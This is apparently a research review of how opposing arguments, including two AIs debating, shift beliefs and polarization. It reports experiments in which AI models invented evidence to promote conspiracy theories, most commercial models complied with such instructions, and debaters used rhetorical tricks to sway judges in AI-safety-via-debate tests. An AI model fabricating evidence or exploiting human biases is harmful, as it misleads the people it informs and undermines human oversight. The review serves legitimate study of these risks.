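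The arguments may also differ in strength. If the true side moves people 12 points and the false side only 6, and people weigh the arguments equally, both fall by 6 points, to 74 and 24. They are then closer to the truth but still 50 points apart.

A little algebra covers all these cases. Let *p* be the number of points by which the case for the rumour moves someone who welcomes it, and *c* the same for the case against. Let *w* be the weight people give to the unwelcome case, where 1 means full weight. Then:

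believer's change = *p* − *wc*

sceptic's change = *wp* − *c*

change in the gap = (1 − *w*)(*p* + *c*)

change in the average = (1 + *w*)(*p* − *c*) / 2

A backfire effect would make *w* negative, so an experiment that shows no backfire suggests that *w* is at least zero on average. But the gap grows whenever *w* is below 1, so people can polarize without any backfire, depending on how much more the congenial side moves them.

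The gap also depends on the combined strength of the two arguments, so if *w* is below 1, two excellent advocates polarize people more than two poor ones. The average depends on the difference in strength, so an exchange can bring people closer to the truth on average while driving them apart. If the true side is worth 12 points, the false side is worth 6 and *w* is one half, the believer stays at 80 and the sceptic drops from 30 to 21. The average falls 4.5 points towards the truth, and the gap grows by 9.

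The one-sided *Levers* experiments don't establish that *w* is above 1, even though people who disagreed with the AI moved further than people who agreed. This could happen even if everybody treated the evidence alike. Suppose a piece of evidence doubles the odds that the rumour is true. The believer's odds go from 4:1 to 8:1, which raises her rating from 80 to 89. The sceptic's go from 3:7 to 6:7, which raises his from 30 to 46. He moves almost twice as far because he has more room to move.

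Someone who believes a rumour may consider the case against it fairly in a one-sided dialogue, but discount that case once another AI answers it. Estimating *w* for paired advocacy requires experiments in which people hear both sides.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

The best-known experiment of that kind is the 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They selected 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For each study, students first saw a card with the result and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the method, along with criticisms and replies, and rated the change in their views again.

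Both groups rated the study that agreed with them more highly. Supporters gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 for quality and the other −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. After reading everything, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against. Lord and colleagues concluded that research on such issues "will frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate".

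Students' ratings after seeing only the result cards closely resemble the 86-and-24 outcome. Supporters reported moving 1.3 points towards the death penalty after the study in its favour and 0.7 away after the study against it. Opponents reported moving 0.4 points towards it and 0.9 away. Both groups moved in the direction of each result, but they ended up further apart because each result had a larger effect on the students who already agreed with it. The backfire appeared only after students had read the details and criticisms, when both groups reported that even the unwelcome study had strengthened their view.

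People can show this pattern without thinking irrationally. Someone with good reasons to trust the water company also has reason to doubt a document that accuses it. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that people can polarize after mixed evidence even when they evaluate it without bias. If they are right, *w* could be below 1 even among people who are trying to be fair.

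### What happens with a comparison group

The 1979 study has two weaknesses. It had no comparison group, because every student read the mixed evidence. It also relied on the students to judge how their own views had changed, and a student asked that may answer by restating which side she is on.

Later studies suggest that the second problem is serious. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation across four studies, and polarization in how people said their views on the death penalty had changed. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared ratings from before and after the evidence found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996) are slightly less categorical. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, they call genuine polarization "a real but infrequent outcome" of mixed evidence, and they don't count people who go from no opinion to a moderate one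 as polarized.

Guess and Coppock repeated the death penalty experiment in 2014 with a comparison group and, according to a later correction to their paper, 686 participants. They randomly assigned people to read two studies that found deterrence, two that found the opposite, two inconclusive ones, or a mixture. The 118 people who read one study on each side reported polarizing even more than the Stanford students had, by 2.6 points in one direction and 3.1 in the other.

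In the randomized comparison, by contrast, people who read one study on each side believed more strongly that the death penalty reduces crime than people who read two inconclusive studies. The difference was 0.28 points on a seven-point scale among supporters and 0.30 among opponents. This resembles the 74-and-24 outcome, in which one case is a little stronger and both groups move towards it, although here the studies on both sides were fictional.

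Support for the death penalty itself changed less. It rose by an estimated 0.19 points among supporters and 0.06 among opponents, so the gap between the camps grew by 0.13 points, with a rough 95% interval from a narrowing of 0.24 to a widening of 0.50. The camps were about four points apart. If that gap had widened in the same proportion as the one that went from 50 to 62, it would have grown by about one point. The experiment can't rule out some polarization, but it makes a one-point widening unlikely.

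Their minimum wage experiment, with 1,169 people, gave similar results. Participants watched two videos, and some saw one for raising the minimum wage and one against. Those who saw both sides named a higher ideal minimum wage than people who watched neutral videos, by about $0.60 an hour among opponents of an increase and $0.49 among supporters.

The only hint of polarization came from one of the four mixed pairs of videos. The standard deviation of people's preferred wage was $4.28 after that pair, compared with $2.77 after the neutral videos. For the other three mixed pairs, it was between $2.94 and $3.32. A wider spread alone doesn't establish backlash.

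These materials were calm, and nobody could reply to them. Guess and Coppock suggest that evidence might still push people apart in contentious settings where the two sides routinely insult each other. Hearing two AIs attack each other's supporters would be more like those settings than hearing two that stuck to the evidence.

### Moving the same way by different amounts

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, a draft book on many such experiments, Coppock (2021) distinguishes two versions of the idea that persuasion works alike on everyone. In the strong version, information has exactly the same effect on every group (*w* = 1). In the weak version, no group moves against the information (*w* ≥ 0). Coppock accepts that the strong version is false, because large experiments sometimes find significant differences between groups, but argues that these differences rarely matter politically.

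One of Coppock's own examples shows how far the two versions can differ. He and two colleagues had 860 people recruited online read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Support rose by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale among Republicans and by 0.54 among Democrats. Coppock presents this as clear evidence of parallel persuasion, and it is not backfire. But Republicans already favoured the flat tax more, so the gap between the parties, which began at just over a point, grew by 0.59. The article had about half as much effect on Democrats as on Republicans, the same ratio as in the 86-and-24 example.

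Ten days later, 80% of the effect remained among Republicans and 58% among Democrats, so the extra gap was still about 0.59 points. The article did name its author's party, and Coppock's theory excludes messages about which group supports what, because such messages can push groups in opposite directions. In a second sample of 518 policy professionals, the effects were 0.52 and 0.29 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

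*Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) records an online discussion of this problem among five political scientists. John Sides distinguished cases where the party that moves more catches up with the other from cases where it pulls further away. Diana Mutz pointed out that even perfectly parallel movement never produces agreement. Andrew Little argued that motivated reasoning will often weaken the effect of unwelcome information without reversing it. If so, the absence of backfire is weak evidence that people reason without bias.

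The randomized tests of mixed evidence suggest that *w* is often close to 1 when people read short, neutral texts, but the flat tax experiment shows that it can be much lower for a partisan article. Party labels may make things worse. *Endorsements vs. Information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports both backlash and parallel persuasion from messages about COVID-19.

### An AI that argues for the false side

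How far a false case can offset a true one depends on *p* and *c*. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured both, with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An AI, assigned a side at random, then argued for or against the theory. In all but the third experiment, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check of the first three experiments classified 91% of the theories as false.

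| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims in the case for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

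In the first two experiments, the false side was about as persuasive as the true one. None of the experiments had a control group, so this is less certain than the total difference between the two groups, which was 25.7 points in the first experiment. But regression to the mean shouldn't have been large, since the average rating began at 55.

The debunking and promoting AIs changed people's beliefs by similar amounts on average, but in the first experiment the debunking AI produced more large changes. It moved 16% of people by 40 points or more in its direction, compared with only 7% for the promoting AI. Many people seem to have concluded that their theory might have some merit, while a smaller number changed their minds more completely and gave theirs up.

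Participants' impressions of the AI did not help them spot the false case. They rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale), and they found the promoting AI less adversarial and about equally unbiased. This may be because it was supporting an idea they already found partly credible.

### Accuracy and correction

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Its ability to promote theories fell by roughly two thirds, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. But even when the model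 did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as without the instruction. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because they did not separately preregister this experiment.

The false side kept some of its persuasive power because the model could still mislead people by presenting facts selectively. An opposing AI that checked only whether each statement was true would miss this.

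When instructed to promote conspiracy theories in the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against them. Belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly followed the instructions, so an organizer can't assume that a commercial model's safeguards will keep it from arguing for the false side.

People who had heard an AI promote a theory then received a correction. The researchers told them that the AI might have used fabricated information, and GPT-4o rebutted its false claims in a new conversation. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the promoting AI invented evidence, and fell to 10% after the correction. Across the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to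 5.8 points below its level before the AI promoted the theory.

This is the closest these experiments come to hearing both sides, and the result was better than adding the two effects would predict. A rise of 13.6 followed by an ordinary debunking effect of 12.1 would have left people slightly above their starting point. But the correcting AI had advantages that neither side would have in a debate between equals. It had the full transcript, the first AI's instructions and the last word, and people already knew that someone had probably deceived them.

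The true side also had more effect on what people said they would post publicly. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that debunking bots could therefore have an advantage when they compete with promoting bots online, even if both change private beliefs equally.

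### When a false case cancels a true one

These effects can serve as *p* and *c* in the water company example. With standard GPT-4o on both sides and equal weights, a rise of 11.9 and a fall of 12.9 almost cancel, leaving the believer at 79 and the sceptic at 29. A debunking AI alone would have left them at about 67 and 17. With the accuracy instruction, they would end at about 74 and 24, compared with 69 and 19 after the debunking AI alone. Adding an advocate for the false claim thus reduces the correction by about 12 points when the advocate may invent evidence, and by about 5 when it may not.

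This seems a likelier harm than backfire. It requires only a false case that persuades about as well as a true one, which several models have already produced, and it can happen even when people are open to changing their minds and treat both sides fairly. An organizer could also make the problem worse by accident, because the instructions that made models most persuasive in the *Levers* experiments also made them less accurate. Human messages can have a similar problem. In the online conversation about Coppock's book, James Druckman said that some corrections of misperceptions in his own research had not held up against competing information.

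Whether cancellation counts as a harm depends on what people would have heard otherwise. Hearing both AIs leaves people more mistaken than hearing only the one that debunks the rumour, but it prevents the rise in belief of about 12 points that comes from hearing only the one that promotes it. When nobody knows in advance which side is right, hearing both protects people from hearing only the wrong one.

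The calculation assumes that results from undecided people apply to committed ones. Costello and colleagues recruited people within a range that includes the sceptic at 30 but not the believer at 80. The 2024 experiments found that debunking works on people like her, but these four experiments don't show whether a promoting AI would strengthen her belief further or how much of the debunking effect it would undo. The calculation also assumes that both AIs are equally capable, that people pay equal attention to them, and that their effects fade at the same rate.

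The most doubtful assumption is that each case keeps its strength when the other AI can answer it. A false case that relies on an invented document loses much of its force if the opponent shows that the document doesn't exist, and the true side could then win by more than adding the separate effects would predict. But a skilled advocate for the false side can also cast doubt on real evidence, or make many claims that take longer to rebut than to make. One-sided experiments can't determine which of these effects is larger, because only the person being persuaded can answer the AI.

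## What happened when people heard two AIs argue opposite sides?

If a false case persuades about as well as a true one, hearing both should leave people roughly where they started. Experiments with two AIs arguing opposite sides can test that prediction, and most of them come from AI safety research. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AIs as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that someone who couldn't find the answer alone could still pick the better-supported side.

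Researchers in this field call the listener a judge. They usually compare debate with a dialogue in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is right in only half the cases. They mostly want to know whether judges reach the right answer, so they measure accuracy and confidence more often than attitudes.

### COVID-19 claims, with believers and sceptics as judges

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 Americans who take online studies for pay. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics. In each session, a participant acting as judge read a factual claim, such as one about how well cloth masks work, decided whether it was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, citing sources the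 researchers had supplied, and the judge could question either copy. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer. Afterwards the judge answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, on claims that experts had checked against scientific articles.

According to the abstract, debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures compare judges' final accuracy after a debate with their final accuracy after hearing a single adviser, so they don't measure how much judges improved from before the debate to after it.

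| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Difference in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points from where they started. The 15.2-point gap between debate and the single adviser is so large for mainstream judges because the adviser made them less accurate. The sceptics' 4.7-point gap could easily be chance (p = 0.2), although a caption in the paper gives a p-value below 0.01. Sceptics also happened to start 2.7 points higher in the debate sessions, so they gained only 2 points more from debate than from the adviser.

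The paper reports no test of whether the sceptics' own 7-point gain is distinguishable from zero. The published percentages imply that sceptics switched from wrong to right in about 38 of their 216 debates and from right to wrong in about 23. If switches were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Most judges judged several debates, which probably makes the true uncertainty a little larger. The evidence is clearer on a measure that combines confidence with correctness. Sceptics moved 14.6 points towards the truth after debates and mainstream judges moved 15.3, and both changes were statistically significant.

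### Did the two arguments cancel out?

When people heard from only one adviser, arguments for the right answer raised their accuracy by about 22 points, and arguments for the wrong answer lowered it by about 23. These figures combine results from different kinds of session. Debates raised accuracy by 7 points, although adding the two single-adviser effects predicts a drop of about 1 point.

The next table shows how often judges switched their answer. The debate column is a calculation from the paper's figures for accuracy and switching.

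| Judge's first answer | Switched after an adviser who agreed | Switched after an adviser who disagreed | Switched after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10% | 51% | 15% |
| Wrong | 19% | 75% | 45% |

When a single AI argued for the wrong answer, half of the judges who had started out right changed their minds. When a second AI argued for the right answer, only 15% did, close to the 10% who did after hearing a single AI that agreed with them. Hearing both sides also reduced the share of mistaken judges who corrected themselves, from 75% when they heard only the AI arguing for the right answer to 45%. But this loss was smaller than the gain among judges who had started out right, and there were more of those judges.

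This comparison also tests for backlash. If the AI arguing for the truth had repelled people, judges with the right answer should have abandoned it more often once that AI joined in. They abandoned it less often, and this was true of sceptics too. Among sceptics who started out right, 39% switched after hearing only a wrong adviser, compared with about 17% after a debate.

Rahman and colleagues found that judges ended up on the single adviser's side in 60% of the sessions in which it disagreed with them. This casts doubt on their claim that the adviser's disagreement often triggered resistance. Mainstream judges lost accuracy with a single adviser mainly because wrong advisers persuaded them.

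One weakness is that the same people may not have judged both kinds of session. The average number of sessions per person implies that about 51 people judged debates and all 68 judged a single adviser. If the 17 or so who judged no debates were less careful than the rest, debate would look better than it is.

### Did the two camps end up further apart?

Mainstream judges were 2.2 points more accurate than sceptics before the debates and 2.1 points more accurate afterwards, so the gap did not widen. The benefits look unequal only when the debates are compared with the single adviser.

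But a gap in accuracy is a poor measure of polarization. If sceptics are right about one of two claims and mainstream judges are right about the other, both groups score 50% but disagree about both claims. Both groups' scores could also rise while their disagreement grew or shrank. The experiment also didn't measure whether judges had changed their attitudes to vaccine mandates, for example, or to people in the other camp.

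The confidence ratings contain one possible sign of entrenchment. Mainstream judges who stayed wrong after a debate became 9.9 points more confident in their wrong answer, even though they had heard a good rebuttal. Those who stayed wrong after hearing a single adviser became 20.0 points more confident. The increase after debates doesn't establish that hearing the true case strengthened judges' wrong beliefs, because those who stayed wrong may have found the false case convincing.

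Overall, judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debates than after hearing a single adviser. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than their score after debates but better than their score after a single adviser.

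Arguments for both sides don't always help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people checked answers from a model they knew was usually right. In one, arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but neither study found an overall advantage for the methods it tested. These people had good reason to trust one answer from the start, whereas judges in the COVID-19 debates had no such reason to favour either AI.

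### Technologies that few people know about

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which people have weaker opinions, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. Their five experiments had 507 participants in total, and each person judged only one debate or conversation.

Participants first chose between two general statements, such as whether or not humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research and gave up. They rated their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about the specific statements, and answered again. Each copy wrote three short arguments, and participants could not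 ask questions.

In the main debate experiment, with 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after adjusting for the number of tests). Four people (4.35%) switched from the right answer to the wrong one, and 19 (20.65%) switched from wrong to right. Among 80 people who talked with a single AI expert, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 22.5% switching from right to wrong and 20% from wrong to right. Their confidence still rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points in the debate group.

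The debate group started well below chance, which left it more room to improve. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, and their results were weaker. In one group of 127 people, 5.5% moved away from the truth and 16.5% moved towards it. In the other, of 105 people, 13.3% moved away and 17.1% moved towards it.

Combining all three groups gives a better estimate than the main experiment alone. Of 324 people, 7.7% moved from right to wrong and 17.9% from wrong to right, and accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. The net gain of 10 points is smaller than the 16 points in the main experiment, but still much larger than chance would readily produce.

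The data also bear on polarization, because people's general beliefs divide them into camps that lean towards opposite answers. Before the debate, 61.7% of people with the correct general belief chose the true specific statement, compared with 20.0% of people with the mistaken one. Afterwards, the figures were 70.2% and 44.4%. Both camps moved towards the truth, and the gap between them shrank from 42 points to 26. Across the three groups, the gap shrank from about 37 points to 26, although a rough test gives p = 0.06 for that change.

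The experiment had no control group that read the statements and answered twice without a debate, so some of the narrowing might be regression to the mean. People can also be wrong about these topics without having defended their view for years, so the results are better evidence about correcting ignorance than about changing views people are committed to.

The benefit was less certain when the researchers asked about a related statement that the AIs had not debated. After reading about one aspect of a technology, 89 people answered a question about a different aspect, and 58.4% were right. The confidence interval, from 49% to 67%, includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

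Language models that judged the same debates had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models already knew many of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did, and their results can't replace experiments on human listeners.

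### Can rhetorical tricks decide the debate?

An AI arguing for the truth may lose its advantage if its opponent exploits weaknesses in human judgement. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They planned for 400 participants and analysed data from 369. Each participant read one debate about a detective story they had not seen. One AI accused the real culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and the participant chose between them, earning an extra 50 cents for a correct verdict.

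In most debates, one side used a trick while its opponent's text stayed the same. It repeated or built on a point it had made early (anchoring), used technical jargon, used logical fallacies, or wrote more. The researchers gave the trick to the AI accusing the culprit in some debates and to the AI accusing the innocent suspect in others, so they could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

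On average, tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). An AI that would otherwise win half of its debates would win about 59% of them with a trick. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not be due to length. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six language models, so unscreened tricks might have less effect.

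Some readers may have noticed the tricks. The 88 people who correctly named the side that had used one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. They seem to have discounted the trick rather than turned against the speaker, since a backlash should have pushed the figure well below half. But it isn't clear whether they noticed the trick before choosing a side. The researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and someone who had just rejected a side had a motive to call it biased.

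People reached the right verdict 63% of the time when the AI accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But each story had a fixed order, and that AI spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. With only four stories, the difference could also have arisen because the two mysteries where it spoke first were easier to solve.

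Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found the opposite pattern when the AIs took turns and a language model judged the debate. The judge tended to favour whichever AI spoke second. No humans judged these debates, so we can't conclude from them whether speaking first or second would help an AI with a human audience.

The two figures for speaking order also imply that people identified the culprit only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The truth had a much weaker advantage here than in the COVID-19 debates. Both advocates had to stick to facts from the story, and each chose the facts that suited its suspect. The advocate for the wrong suspect could therefore make its case without false statements, which left its opponent less to expose.

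### When the person argues one side

In another kind of exchange, the person supplies one side of the argument and an AI supplies the other. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 527 Republicans and Democrats. The main session covered postal voting, federal health policy, trade unions, and oil and gas drilling.

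GPT-5.1 took one side of an issue, and the person had to argue the other. Some people defended their own view while the AI argued against it. Others played devil's advocate, so the AI defended what they believed. The AI either tried to win a debate or looked for common ground in a discussion. Another 58 people wrote an essay, for or against their own view, without an AI.

People who defended their own view moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side than the devil's advocates did (p = 0.021), and 0.43 further than people who wrote an essay for their own view (p = 0.017). The difference between how they rated people who agreed with them on the issue and people who disagreed also shrank more than it did among the devil's advocates.

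Among people defending their own view, the debate and the discussion had similar effects, with no sign of entrenchment in either. Based on school and university debates, the researchers had expected that defending one's own position would entrench it, and that an adversarial AI would make this worse. The finding fits a result from *Just the facts*, where telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs.

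One outcome, support for democratic norms, got worse among people who defended their view against the AI, relative to people who wrote the matching essay (p = 0.024). Before the conversation, 44% of all responses were at the top of that scale, so the measure could detect a decline much more easily than an improvement. The finding deserves another test, but it isn't evidence that people hardened their views on the issue they had discussed.

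Two weeks later, 350 people came back for a conversation on a new topic. This time the researchers asked about opponents on the new issue, and those who had defended their own view no longer showed reduced dislike. This shows that the goodwill did not carry over to other disagreements, but not whether it lasted on the original one.

The weaker result for devil's advocates may matter for debates between two AIs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing a knowledgeable AI back their real opinion discouraged people from reconsidering it. When two AIs argue opposite sides, everyone who starts with an opinion hears an AI back it. If that explanation is right, the supporting AI could make the opposing case less persuasive without making people hostile to it. The explanation is still a guess, partly because making the opposing case oneself is harder than listening to an AI make it, and 17% of the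 devil's advocates never argued the side they were assigned.

### Two chatbots on a policy question

A search found no experiment in which one person talks with two persuasive chatbots that argue opposite sides of a policy question. The closest study was *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026), in which six people watched AI-generated debates on 20 social issues, performed as Japanese rap battles. Their stance changed in 63 of 120 cases, though complete reversals were rare. In all 21 cases where they had been undecided, they took a side afterwards.

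Six people can't support an estimate for anyone else, and nobody rated the issues twice without watching a debate.

Carro and colleagues describe a larger version of this design, in which Shi and colleagues (2024) had language models play several characters who debated a controversial issue. The debate did not change people's beliefs more than conventionally presented search results did, but it seemed to protect people strongly prone to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports what one already thinks.

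Other experiments vary what chatbots argue but don't have two of them argue against each other. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compares single chatbots that opposed people's views, reinforced them, or gave a balanced account. People trusted the opposing chatbot less, but it shifted their opinions most. This suggests that a balanced presentation moves people less than a one-sided challenge, as one would expect if two arguments partly cancel. However, a balanced summary by one AI may be duller than a debate between two, and it doesn't let either side answer the other.

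In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people talked with one, three or five chatbots. On one of the topics, three chatbots that disagreed with a person changed the person's opinion more than a single chatbot did. When the chatbots agreed with the person, five made the person's opinion more extreme than three did. A fair contest would therefore need to balance the number of chatbots on each side as well as their quality.

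### What kinds of backlash would have shown up?

The experiments with two AIs could have detected some forms of backlash but not others. The table includes Zhu and colleagues' experiment, although it used only one AI, because it comes closest to measuring political hardening.

| Experiment | Could have detected | Could not have detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | The AI on the true side driving people away from right answers; growing confidence in wrong answers | Anger; camps growing apart in their attitudes |
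| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Two camps moving apart over a factual statement | Anger; hardening among people with long-held commitments |
| Liu and colleagues | People turning against a side that used tricks | Any move away from an earlier view, because nobody gave a verdict beforehand |
| Zhu and colleagues | Firmer views, or more dislike of opponents, after defending one's own side | What a second AI would have added |

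Even where an experiment could detect a harmful change, it couldn't always identify the cause. Someone who switches from the right answer to the wrong one after a debate may have believed the advocate for the wrong answer or resented the advocate for the right one, and their answers alone don't show which. Rahman and colleagues' design can separate these explanations on average, because it also measures the effect of hearing only the advocate for the wrong answer. The same check isn't possible for the technology debates, because the published results don't separate the sessions where the single expert was right from those where it was wrong.

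The small groups are another limitation. In the main technology experiment, 4 of 92 people moved away from the truth (95% confidence interval about 1% to 11%), so a backlash among a few especially committed people could have gone unnoticed.

None of these experiments with two AIs reports the standard questions about anger and negative thoughts, so reactance could have been common in all of them, but the set-up may have kept it low. The researchers asked people to judge which answer to a question was right, usually one about a fact or a fictional crime, and neither AI attacked a view that the judge had chosen as important. A voter who hears two AIs argue about immigration has no correct answer to find, and may take the opposing case as an attack on her side.
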